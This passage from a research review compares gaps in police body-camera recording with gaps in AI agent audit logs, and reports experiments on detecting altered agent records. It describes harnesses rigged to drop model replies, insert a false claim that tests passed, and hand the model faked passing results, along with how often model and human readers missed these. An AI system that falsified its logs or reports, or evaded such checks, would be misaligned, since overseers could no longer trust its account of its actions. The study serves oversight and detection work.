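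Over the year, 220 officers recorded nothing, although they attended 35,036 calls between them, about 159 each. Queensland requires officers to record when they expect to use a police power or force, so many of these calls may not have needed a recording, but it is hard to believe that an officer could attend about 159 calls without needing to record any of them.

Recording also varied by location. In Queensland's Wide Bay Burnett district, about three quarters of officers were among the lowest tenth of recorders in the state. In Phoenix, an officer's precinct helped predict whether the camera was on. When most of a district's officers rarely record, the most likely causes are its managers, its habits or the kind of work it does, and retraining officers one at a time may achieve little.

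In Queensland, officers who recorded more received slightly fewer complaints. The correlation was −0.10, so recording rates account for about 1 percent of the variation in complaints. A low recording rate is a reason to ask an officer about missing videos, but it is weak evidence of other misconduct.

### Which calls they record

Officers in several cities recorded violent crimes more often than other events. In the early Phoenix pilot, officers used cameras in 39 percent of violent offenses, 26.5 percent of property crimes and 6.5 percent of traffic offenses, according to CrimeSolutions.

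In Anaheim, officers were less likely to record other types of event than violent crimes, with odds between 0.148 and 0.663 times those for violent crimes. For example, if officers recorded 60 percent of violent crimes, they would have recorded between 18 and 50 percent of events in each of the other categories.

Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence (2024), in *To activate, or not to activate?*, examined more than a million cases in which a Milwaukee officer attended an event. Officers recorded 41.5 percent of calls from the public and 44.1 percent of activities they started themselves. Some events involved no direct contact, so these figures are not compliance rates. Officers were more likely to record calls about crimes against people than other calls, and more likely to record traffic stops than other activities they started.

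Milwaukee officers also recorded more often when an event ended in a citation, a detention or an arrest. An estimate of how often police encounters end in arrest would therefore be too high if it were based on the videos. The footage would also underrepresent quiet encounters that ended with no formal action, which are the least likely to leave other records.

### Officers' traits explain little

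Huff, White and colleagues (2024), in *An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Police Body-Worn Camera*, studied 149 officers who had to wear cameras in a randomized trial. Individual officers recorded between 0 and 88 percent of their calls for service. Some recorded less over time. Others recorded more at first, then leveled off or declined. Demographics, assignments and measures of performance, such as how much work an officer initiated, explained little of the variation.

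*Activate Compliance*, a study of a ten-month pilot, reports that an officer's experience and gender were related to camera activation. In Phoenix, male officers recorded about 70 percent of incidents and female officers 59 percent.

These findings are compatible. The Phoenix comparison covered more than 146,000 incidents, enough to detect a small difference between groups. But the 11-point gap between the average man and the average woman leaves most of the spread from 0 to 88 percent unexplained. Counting officers' videos is a better way for a department to find those who don't record than predicting from age or sex.

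### What happened when Phoenix changed its rule

Phoenix originally required officers to start recording when they made contact with someone, but from February 2018 they had to start when mobilized for a call. Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, found that policy had a robust effect on activation. Officers recorded 40 percent of incidents under the old rule and 73 percent under the new one.

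The earlier starting point probably makes the rule easier to follow, because an officer still in the car has time to press a button, while one who has just arrived may already be dealing with an argument. Officers also don't have to judge when contact has begun. Minneapolis made a similar change after the shooting of Justine Ruszczyk Damond.

*Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, reports that activation increased by 315 percent after the department announced the change and 295 percent after it took effect. These percentages almost certainly refer to odds. Activation rose by 33 percentage points, from 40 to 73 percent, which made the odds about four times as high (from 2:3 to 2.7:1).

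Activation rose about as much after the department announced the change in August 2017 as it did once the rule applied, so the new wording can't have been the only cause. Officers may have adopted the rule early, or they may have taken the announcement as a sign that managers had started to care. Phoenix had no comparison group under the old rule, and the researchers say their findings should not be considered causal.

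Whatever the cause, the increase lasted. Katz said in May 2022 that activation had reached about 90 percent (Hahne, 2022, *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*).

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger starts a body camera without the officer pressing a button. Police Magazine, a trade publication, traces the idea to a fear that officers under stress would forget to press it. Cameras inside police cars already started when an officer switched on the roof lights. Digital Ally, which makes both kinds of camera, then built a device that starts the body camera when the car's system begins recording.

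Independent evidence on how much these triggers increase recording is scarce. None of the trials above tested them. Atlanta added triggers to its cameras between its two audits, but other changes over those several years could also explain the rise in its recording rate. The federal test that ICE's critics cite examined whether the feature worked, not how many more encounters it would capture.

A trigger can fill only the gaps that occur when its signal is sent. It should help when an officer draws a gun or drives to an emergency with lights on. It will not help with a conversation on foot or a security check in a bar, both of which Philadelphia's officers often left unrecorded. A department could measure the benefit by activating the feature in a random half of its patrol cars and comparing how many dispatches have video in each half.

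### Continuous recording in São Paulo

The Military Police of São Paulo state, Brazil's largest uniformed patrol force, gave officers almost no control over whether to record. Under a program that began in 2020, the cameras recorded the whole shift, and officers could not switch them off. Pressing a button added sound and improved the picture. If an officer forgot to press it, the camera still recorded silent video of the encounter, according to *Nota técnica sobre o uso de câmeras corporais nas operações* (Bueno and Edler, 2024).

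Bueno and Edler describe three evaluations, all of which found fewer killings by police where officers wore body cameras. The Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university, estimated a 57 percent reduction relative to areas without cameras. Another study estimated that cameras prevented 0.81 deaths per battalion per month, or 88 deaths in 18 battalions over six months. In the third, killings by on-duty officers fell by 76 percent between 2019 and 2022 in battalions with cameras and by 33 percent in the rest.

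If killings in the camera battalions would have fallen by the same 33 percent without cameras, those battalions had 64 percent fewer killings than expected. A death is harder to leave out of a report than a shove or a punch, so this outcome is more reliable than the force counts in the trials.

But nobody assigned the cameras at random. At about the same time as the cameras, the police introduced stun guns, set up a commission to review risky incidents and put more pressure on middle managers. Bueno also has a stake in the findings, since she co-wrote one of the three studies and directs the organization that helped produce another.

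Bueno and Edler credit continuous recording for better results than those of most foreign programs. They contrast it with the United States, where they say officers activate cameras in only a third of incidents. That figure comes from the early Phoenix pilot, and later rates in Phoenix and elsewhere were much higher. Reported force also fell by 61 percent in Santa Catarina with cameras that officers started themselves, which complicates their argument. Continuous recording clearly produces more footage, but the São Paulo studies did not compare it with officer-started recording, so they can't show how much of the fall in killings it caused.

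The program also did not prevent a later rise in killings by police. In the first quarter of 2024, on-duty officers killed 72 people in five cities on the São Paulo coast, compared with 17 in the same quarter of 2019. Many died in police operations that followed the killing of officers.

In 2024, the state sought to replace the cameras that recorded continuously. According to the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato, the new ones would start only when the officer pressed the button or when the police operations center noticed that an officer had not followed the protocol and started them remotely. Researchers at NEV/USP (2024), a center for the study of violence at the University of São Paulo, warned that leaving activation to officers could weaken the program.

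The state had argued that the replacement would save money, according to *SL 1696* (STF, 2024), a ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court. Bueno and Edler report that the existing contracts made up only 0.7 percent of the force's spending. In December 2024 the court ordered the state to keep continuous recording until evidence showed that the new ways of starting the cameras were technically feasible and effective (STF, 2024).

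Remote activation might work well for dispatched calls, because the operations center knows where it sent the officer and can see whether the camera is on. If an officer stops someone on the street without telling the center, nobody there has a reason to check. A camera that records continuously would capture at least video of that stop. The Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2025), a research organization that favors continuous recording, also recommends routine audits of the footage.

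## What agent frameworks and products in use fail to record

The police audits count events that have no video. The evidence on agent logs comes instead from researchers who inspect the code that writes a log, testers who perform an action and look for its entry, and vendors who state in their documentation what their products leave out. These methods can show that a gap exists, and often why, but seldom how many real events went unrecorded because of it.

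A gap can have four kinds of cause. A *default* leaves a record turned off until someone changes a setting. A *fault* omits an entry that the vendor's documentation or the product's normal behavior would lead a reader to expect. A *design choice* is a developer's decision to build the software without a certain record, or to put another aim ahead of recording. A *deliberate exemption* keeps something out of the record on purpose, usually for privacy. The cause determines who can close the gap. A customer can change a default, for instance, but usually only the vendor can repair a fault.

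### Sixteen frameworks that outsiders have to trust

Dai and colleagues inspected sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen came from an earlier survey of coding agents, and the sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

A framework scored "present" if it kept an append-only log, protected by a hash chain, a signature or something similar, that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. A lasting log made for auditing scored "partial" if there was nothing independent of the framework to check it against. Everything else scored "absent", including session files that exist only so a user can resume work.

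Of the sixteen frameworks, none scored "present", three scored "partial" and thirteen scored "absent". Earlier versions of the same frameworks did no better. The researchers also graded the main session record on a finer scale. In fourteen of the sixteen, either that record does not last or the software rewrites or deletes it in normal use. Even an honest company that runs one of these fourteen may therefore be unable to produce the original session record.

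A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each framework's code three times for each property. It was not told what the researchers expected, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict. The majority verdict became the score. A second Claude model then looked for places the first might have missed, which raised one framework from "absent" to "partial". A model from another company, DeepSeek, repeated the exercise and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, differing only on aider, which it scored "partial" instead of "absent".

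The human check was weaker. Two people re-judged 33 of the model's verdicts on other properties, such as whether a project has automated tests of its main loop. Their combined verdict matched the model's on 26, or 79 percent, one short of the 80 percent threshold set in advance, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The shortfall is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted every disagreement between the two people as a "partial" that could not match the model's verdict. Individually, they agreed with the model on 29 and 28 of the 33.

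But none of the 33 concerned the record that outsiders could check. Of the sixteen verdicts on that record, people re-judged only the disputed one on aider, and they ruled it "absent". The finding that no framework passes therefore depends almost entirely on the judgments of two language models. It is still easy to believe, because a record with an independent writer needs a separate process, which would be hard to overlook in the code. The code is also public, so anyone who knows of a counterexample can point to it.

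The finding covers only the frameworks as released, and a company that uses one can add an independent record, such as a mail gateway's log. Four of the sixteen projects had received five or fewer code changes in the previous year, so they may have few users. A log that nobody outside can check might still be complete.

### The tool calls that SWE-agent refused

SWE-agent, an open-source harness for programming tasks, does not save the model replies it rejects or its rejection messages. Dai and colleagues ran it as released with GPT-5.5 and compared its records with a separate log of everything SWE-agent and the model sent each other. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls. SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of them, or 9 percent, and 19 runs had at least one missing.

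SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply, and 21 of the missing calls came in replies that contained several. Another 14 included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the remaining two. In the 35 explained cases, SWE-agent sent the model an error message and prompted it again, but a later reader of the record would not learn of the refusal.

Omitting refused calls from a log does little to hinder an investigator who wants to know what damage an agent did, because the harness never carried those calls out. The omission matters much more to someone who wants to know what the agent tried to do, such as whether it kept requesting something it was not allowed to have.

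How often the fault occurs depends on the model. In 28 runs with each model, SWE-agent produced 4 misleading records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5, which often adds the setting that SWE-agent rejects. All runs used the same version of the harness. A company could therefore test its logs with one model, find them complete, and later introduce a gap by switching to another model.

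Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with the separate log and found that 33, or 9 percent, would mislead a reader. They counted a record as misleading if it lacked something the model had produced or presented the harness's own text as the model's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of the 33, which made up 37 percent of its 84 records. The other four harnesses had 2 misleading records among 281, so the average of 9 percent describes none of them well. The count is slightly low because four more SWE-agent records lacked a call but fell below a threshold the researchers had fixed beforehand.

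No run lasted longer than seven minutes. An agent that works for a day makes far more calls. If each call has a similar chance of going missing, nearly every long SWE-agent record would lack some calls.

### Events that Microsoft documented but did not log

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes gaps in the log of administrative activity in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents. Microsoft states that it logs this activity by default for every customer. To test whether the log was complete, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created a test agent in August 2025, changed its settings, waited a day and searched the log.

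Four types of event that Microsoft had documented were missing from the log: changes to how an agent authenticates its users, changes to its detailed activity logging, sharing the agent, and publishing it. Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed all four by October 5. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft said it was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match, without adding anything to the log.

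In November, Datadog found that the entries for authentication and detailed logging were again missing in some tests. Microsoft said in December that it was developing a further fix, but in March 2026 its engineers reported that they could not reproduce the behavior. Both companies may be describing their tests accurately. If a change leaves an entry four times out of five, an engineer who tries it three times has about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent) of finding every entry in place. It therefore takes many tests to confirm or rule out an intermittent fault.

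The repair did not restore the missing entries from before October. For that period, Datadog Security Labs suggests searching sign-in records and the entries for creating and deleting agents. These can show who was working with Copilot Studio, but not which settings they changed.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, another Microsoft product, had a fault that affected ordinary office work. Copilot can read a company's files to answer an employee's question, and the audit log should name each file it used. On July 4, 2025, an employee of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes left files out. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the employee was testing a new feature that relied on the log, not looking for weaknesses. Because the omission could happen by chance, Pistachio concluded that any customer with Copilot probably had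 an incomplete log. Pistachio gives no rate, so this conclusion rests on how easily one person ran into the problem. The chief technology officer of another security company, Zenity, had disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log still had an entry for such an exchange, but without the file's name. Nian and colleagues distinguish *action coverage*, the share of relevant actions that appear in a record at all, from *record fidelity*, the share of necessary details recorded for each action. A company that compared the number of questions employees had asked with the number of log entries would have found nothing wrong, even though the log did not show who had read a confidential file.

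Microsoft rated this fault "important" too and had fixed it by August 18. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix soon afterwards and found that the log named the files, as it should, though this was only one test.

Microsoft told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. It would not assign a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because it reserves those for cases where customers have to act, and this repair was automatic. That reasoning suits flaws that do no harm once repaired, but people still consult log entries made before the repair. Hospitals and other regulated organizations may have to show who had access to a record in spring 2025. If nobody told them about the fault, they will take a missing file name as evidence that Copilot did not use the file.

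### Logging that gives way to the agent

Elastic, which makes log-search software, gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent and then realized it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script that fixes this. The script works with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor has *hooks*, points in its work where it calls an outside program.

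Before running a command, Cursor sends Elastic's script a description of it and waits for permission. The script grants permission immediately and writes the log entry afterwards, so if the write fails, the command still runs but leaves no entry. Cursor also proceeds by default if the script stops without responding, although a customer can set any hook to block the action instead.

Elastic chose this order because its engineers reasoned that developers would uninstall a tool that held them up, leaving their company with no record at all. This argument is fair for the thousands of routine file reads but weaker for the few actions that could do serious harm. Because each hook has its own setting, a company could let routine actions proceed even when the logger fails and require a working logger for the dangerous ones.

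In the two months after the rollout, the script collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Readers can't tell from that total how many events are missing, just as they can't from the tens of thousands of videos from Philadelphia's 22nd District. Failures may also cluster, since Elastic found that its hooks sometimes malfunctioned after Cursor updated itself.

The rollout also created a gap. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the script collected nothing on a machine until the user restarted Cursor. Meanwhile, Elastic's management software reported a successful installation on every machine. An auditor who accepted that report as proof of logging would have been wrong about every machine whose user had not yet restarted Cursor.

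To protect its staff, Elastic also limited what the script records. It logs commands, file paths and tool names, but not prompts, model replies or file contents. Elastic published this rule internally before the rollout and met no objection to the principle. Because the prompts are missing, an investigator can find out that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the developer had asked it to.

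### Cloud services that log model calls only on request

Amazon's Bedrock does not log model calls until the customer turns logging on, and the other large cloud providers have similar defaults.

Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, has separate logs for administration and use, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Customers cannot turn off the administration logs, which record events such as the creation or deletion of a model endpoint. The usage logs, which cover requests to a model, additions to an agent's session and code that runs in a sandbox, are off by default. Recording the full text of prompts and replies requires another setting, which is also off by default according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*.

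Microsoft makes a similar distinction for the OpenAI models it hosts. According to the 2025 version of its *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, the activity log is automatic, but the service does not collect or store the more detailed resource logs until the customer creates a setting for them. GitLab, a software development platform, has its own agents, and its *Audit AI events* states that GitLab does not store their audit events by default.

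| Service | Off until the customer acts | Still missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and replies | Calls through some of Amazon's other endpoints |
| Google Agent Platform | Logs of model use; prompts and replies | Exchanges over 10 MB; Claude calls through global or multi-region endpoints |
| Azure OpenAI | Resource logs | Depends on the logs the customer selects |
| GitLab Duo agents | Stored audit events | Prompts, replies and tool content in some workflows |

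Cost is one reason for these defaults. Google Cloud lets customers log only a fraction of their requests to save on storage. If Google picks the requests at random, a 10 percent sample can give an unbiased estimate of how often an agent does something, unlike footage selected by officers. But the sample is poorly suited to investigating a single incident, because it has a 90 percent chance of missing the request that matters.

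The 10 MB limit is a different sort of omission because it depends on the size of an exchange, which is not random. Ten megabytes holds more than a million words of plain text, so the limit will mostly affect requests that carry images or other large files. Those requests would be especially relevant to an auditor investigating leaked documents.

Anthropic keeps its feed of customers' activity for six years, but the feed, like Bedrock's log, starts only when the customer enables it, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题* (a Chinese-language FAQ).

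Defaults are at least easy to change. In GitLab, the owner of a group can turn on storage and lock the setting so that no project in the group can turn it off. Companies that run their own GitLab gateway also have to configure it to forward events, or the dashboard will show none.

### Private modes and zero retention

Under *zero data retention*, an AI provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after answering. The customer can still keep its own log, but the agreement removes the provider's copy, which may be the only one the customer's staff could not have edited.

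The phrase "zero retention" can cover less than it suggests. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Google keeps its abuse-detection logs for up to 90 days by default, though standard customers can ask for an exemption. IntuitionLabs also says that eight separate areas determine whether a customer's data on Google's platform really has zero retention. This account is second-hand, but it gives auditors good reason to ask for the individual settings instead of accepting the label.

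For certain advanced Claude models on its platform, Google Cloud can send Anthropic a tamper-proof log of requests and replies in real time so that Anthropic can watch for abuse. The customer has to consent to the terms but doesn't have to turn on any logging of its own, so it might have no record of what its agent asked the model to do, while Anthropic has a complete one. An auditor who asks only that customer would wrongly conclude that no record exists.

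Some private modes for individual users hide a chat from the user's history but not from the employer's export. Incognito chats on Claude's business plans reportedly work this way.

Companies have reasons besides privacy to keep fewer records. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that records of the files Copilot consulted could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files. This gives some legal departments a reason to prefer short retention, even though complete logs would help security teams investigate the company's own agents.

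### Sorting the gaps by cause

| Gap | Cause | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| No record that outsiders can check, in sixteen frameworks | Design choice | Present in every version inspected |
| SWE-agent's refused calls | Fault | Present in the July 2026 version |
| Four Copilot Studio events | Fault | Microsoft repaired them in October 2025; Datadog later found two inconsistent |
| File names in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log | Fault | Microsoft repaired it in August 2025; older entries remain incomplete |
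| Actions that proceed when Elastic's logger fails | Design choice | Intended |
| Prompts and file contents in Elastic's log | Deliberate exemption | Intended |
| Model calls on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds; GitLab's stored events | Default | Off until the customer acts |
| Google exchanges over 10 MB; calls through some Amazon endpoints | Design choice | Documented |
| Provider's copy under zero retention | Deliberate exemption | Agreed by contract or setting |

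Some of these labels are debatable. A default is also a choice by the vendor, and nobody outside the SWE-agent project knows whether its programmers decided against saving refused replies or never thought about it. The label can also change. MintMCP, which sells a tool for monitoring agents, reported that none of Anthropic's audit systems covered Cowork and that no setting could change this. Anthropic has since added Cowork sessions to its Compliance API, so a gap that was once a design choice now depends largely on whether the customer has access to the API and uses it.

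Faults are the hardest of the four to allow for, because a careful auditor can read about the other three in advance in the settings, documentation or contract. The documentation for both Copilot products described a record that the software did not reliably produce, so reading it would have made an auditor trust the log more.

### Incidents without a usable log

Testers discovered the Copilot faults when they could not find log entries for actions they knew they had taken. The faults are therefore not examples of investigators trying and failing to reconstruct an agent's actions. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its catalog of AI incidents, classifies the Microsoft 365 fault as an incident because it weakened companies' ability to detect unauthorized access, but describes no specific harm.

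Before Elastic's rollout, the agent worked under each developer's account, in programs the developer had started, so security software on the laptop could detect a command but not identify whether the developer or the agent had issued it. If a command had leaked a password then, Elastic would have known which laptop it came from but would have had to rely on the developer's memory for the rest. The unexplained fourth email in Zhao's example raises the same problem of a shared account.

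Public catalogs are a poor guide to how often this happens, because an unlogged file access, unlike an unrecorded shooting, leaves no physical evidence. The file is unchanged, and the company has no reason to investigate unless the contents turn up somewhere they shouldn't.

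## Experiments on incomplete and altered agent records

A company that finds a gap in an agent's log usually can't find out what happened during it. Researchers can avoid this problem by running agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment where they keep their own full record. They can then remove or change parts of the agent's log and measure who notices. Dai and colleagues did this in a set of experiments called Hearsay.

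### Runs with a known history

The researchers gave fourteen programming tasks to five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. In each task, the agent had to repair a fault in a program that made a test fail. Eight tasks use invented data to reproduce failures from real production incidents. In one of these, a "dry run" option that is supposed to change nothing writes to files. The other six tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs.

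Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for up to seven minutes, producing 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84 runs.

A separate test made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, stating that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The log had its own hash chain, which verified in all 28 runs because aider computes the chain from whatever it has written.

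### How much a careful reader notices

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the logs. With each log, they received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to describe the agent's steps, identify the fault and decide whether anyone had altered the log.

Given the logs of runs that Claude had driven, Claude identified the fault in 91 percent of them, DeepSeek in 81 percent and Gemini in 74 percent. None of the three exceeded 17 percent when given only the final code.

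But the models overestimated the support for their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label those corroborated by something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then determined who had written each passage.

| Reader | Quotations it called corroborated | Corroborated according to the rule | Written outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 22% |
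| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 16% |

The rule is lenient because it counts tool output as corroboration, even though the harness saved that output and could have changed it. The figures in the last column are low partly because the experiment gave the readers only two items from outside the harness. That limit does not explain the gap between the first two columns. Some quotations, including 15 percent of DeepSeek's, did not appear anywhere in the material. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would overstate its corroboration by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30.

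To test whether readers notice alterations, the researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry from 46 logs, changed an entry in 28 (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) and added a false entry to 41. They refined their method until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The results therefore apply to fairly careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to detect.

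Each reader saw one version at a time. Twenty people also took part; three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided. I calculated the last column of the table by applying the rates to a hypothetical auditor's 100 logs, 10 of them altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Correct flags among 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 5 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5 of 23 |
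| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 9 of 46 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 4 of 12 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, mainly because it flagged so many logs. Claude's flags would be the most useful, but half of them would be wrong, and Claude would miss half of the altered logs.

Removed entries were harder to detect than invented ones. Claude detected 66 percent of the invented entries but only 39 percent of the removed ones. DeepSeek flagged 22 percent of the logs with an entry removed and 20 percent of the unaltered logs, so it could hardly distinguish between the two.

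The researchers got a similar result with the false logs aider had written when they asked the models directly whether each log was a faithful account. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. It flagged all 14 logs with the invented sentence, probably because the sentence mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, but it flagged honest logs at the same rate, also 11 of 14.

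Claude caught the invented sentence only when it had a reason to be suspicious. When the researchers simply asked what had happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An investigator who reads a log to find out why a program broke is asking the same kind of question.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so the researchers recorded both. A relay program logged every request to the model and every reply, and the sandbox logged every process the operating system started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues call this independent record the ledger.

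This works only if the harness can neither write to the ledger nor reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced both conditions with separate database permissions and a closed network whose only exit was the relay. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

A program then splits the log and the ledger into small units, such as a piece of text from the model or the output of a tool, and compares them in two directions. It first looks for each ledger message in the log, and any message missing there is an omission. It then looks for each log unit in the ledger, and any unit without a match must be invented or altered. Financial auditors trace in the same two directions to test completeness and occurrence.

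Harnesses legitimately log some text that never passes between them and the model. The reverse check therefore needs a short list of exemptions for each log format. Each exemption depends on a unit's position in the log rather than its wording, so a forger can't get one by imitating an exempt phrase.

When aider wrote false records, the first check found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented sentences. But giving the model readers the ledger hardly changed how often they identified the fault in the runs that Claude had driven. The researchers did not ask readers who had the ledger to look for alterations.

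### Alterations found and false alarms

For a harder test, the researchers altered 115 logs from the DeepSeek runs, which they had not used when writing the rules. The program read each log without the original for comparison, as an auditor would. It found 109 of the 115 alterations: 43 of 44 removals, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 additions.

At first, the reverse check raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 clean logs, or 32 percent, even with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. DeepSeek's rate as an ordinary reader was 20 percent. Most of the 37 were flagged because the harness saves the last tool output when a run ends but doesn't send it to the model, so the ledger has no copy. The researchers had allowed for this in one log format and later extended the exemption to two others.

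With every exemption in place, the reverse check flagged only one clean log. But the researchers had written some of those exemptions after seeing these logs, so this figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new ones.

They therefore fixed all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The two checks found 64 of the 66 alterations in those logs, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The first check reported missing messages in 15 of the 84, but those messages really were missing, because SWE-agent doesn't save refused tool calls.

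The reverse check raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but that could mean it was too lax. To rule this out, the researchers compared clean logs with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199 of them. With a sample of 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

The researchers later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. None of the 56 clean logs triggered the reverse check, and the checks found 52 of 56 alterations. The scoring script that the researchers had registered in advance could not read opencode's database export properly, so it counted only 3 of 8 removals as found by the first check. The check found all 8 once the researchers decoded the export, and the total of 52 includes them.

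In an adversarial test, a model with access to the rules added one false entry, designed to pass the checks, to each of 100 logs. The original checks caught 65 of these entries. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers made a one-line repair, and the repaired version caught all 50 in the second round. But it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs that the original version had passed.

### The lie that only the operating system's records exposed

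A harness can also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues built this case with mini-swe-agent by adding code that changed any failing result from the task's test to a passing one before it reached the model or the log.

The model-side ledger can't reveal the false result. The harness did pass that result to the model, so the log and that part of the ledger match. But the sandbox had also logged each program's exit code from the operating system, a number that is normally zero for success and nonzero for failure. Comparing these codes with the harness's log revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to replace. The comparison flagged none of 14 ordinary runs.

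The agents fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the other two, Claude correctly reported that the fault remained when it read only the log, but wrongly reported it as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two cases are very few, but the errors make sense because the ledger repeated the false result, and a second copy of a claim can look like confirmation even when both come from the same source.

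### What the comparison leaves out

The first check looks for missing messages between the harness and the model. The ledger also lists processes and file changes, but the check does not look for those in the harness's log, which has no matching entries for them. Suppose an agent starts a script that then starts five other programs. The log may contain the command that started the script, and the check would report nothing missing. To learn about the five programs, an auditor would have to go through the operating-system entries separately.

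The experiment also could not test whether auditors can detect missing sessions, because the researchers knew how many runs there were. A session on a computer without the relay would leave nothing in the ledger.

Most of the alterations also came after the run had ended. Dai and colleagues kept a live copy of each log, which would expose any later edit even without a two-way comparison. The altered copies stand in for the logs of a harness that writes false logs from the start, but the researchers tested that case directly with only one harness and two kinds of falsehood.

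A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger itself, but the model provider may have another copy of the calls to compare it with. For the main GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, and all 426 matched.

Added delay and storage are unlikely to be the main obstacles. The relay added about a millisecond to a typical call. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the log it checks, although the version the researchers built took up 2.8 times as much space.

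### Protecting the entries that exist

Other systems aim to protect a log's integrity but don't address whether it is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that saves each agent action as an entry with eight fields, including the proposed action, any policy check, any human approval and the effects. A hash chain links the entries. After every 100 entries, the recorder computes one fingerprint for the whole batch and posts it on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it.

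The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic entries at ten positions. They edited, deleted and reordered entries, and created forks, which are two versions of the log that share a beginning and then differ. A dishonest operator could show each version to a different person.

| Protection | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
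| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and batch fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with fingerprints on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. It missed every fork because each version is internally consistent. To detect a fork, someone has to compare the versions with a fingerprint that the operator posted earlier and cannot take back.

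The perfect score for deletions applies only to entries that the recorder wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" and warn that the recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. A similar system for body cameras would have revealed that South Yorkshire Police had deleted footage, but nothing about the shooting in Onondaga County, because the deputy never started his camera.

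Some researchers suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch the recorder off unnoticed, but they have not built such a system.

The structured fields also make logs easier to search. In one test, a text search of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the corresponding field in the new format returned only the relevant match. The test used a staged incident and queries that the researchers wrote themselves, so the advantage would probably be smaller in real investigations.

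Integrity tools and independent records work well together. Dai and colleagues protect their own ledger with a hash chain and a public timestamp so that later changes can be detected.

### Working out who wrote what without a log

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text and no log. For example, someone may have copied a report by several agents into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting that information into the text itself.

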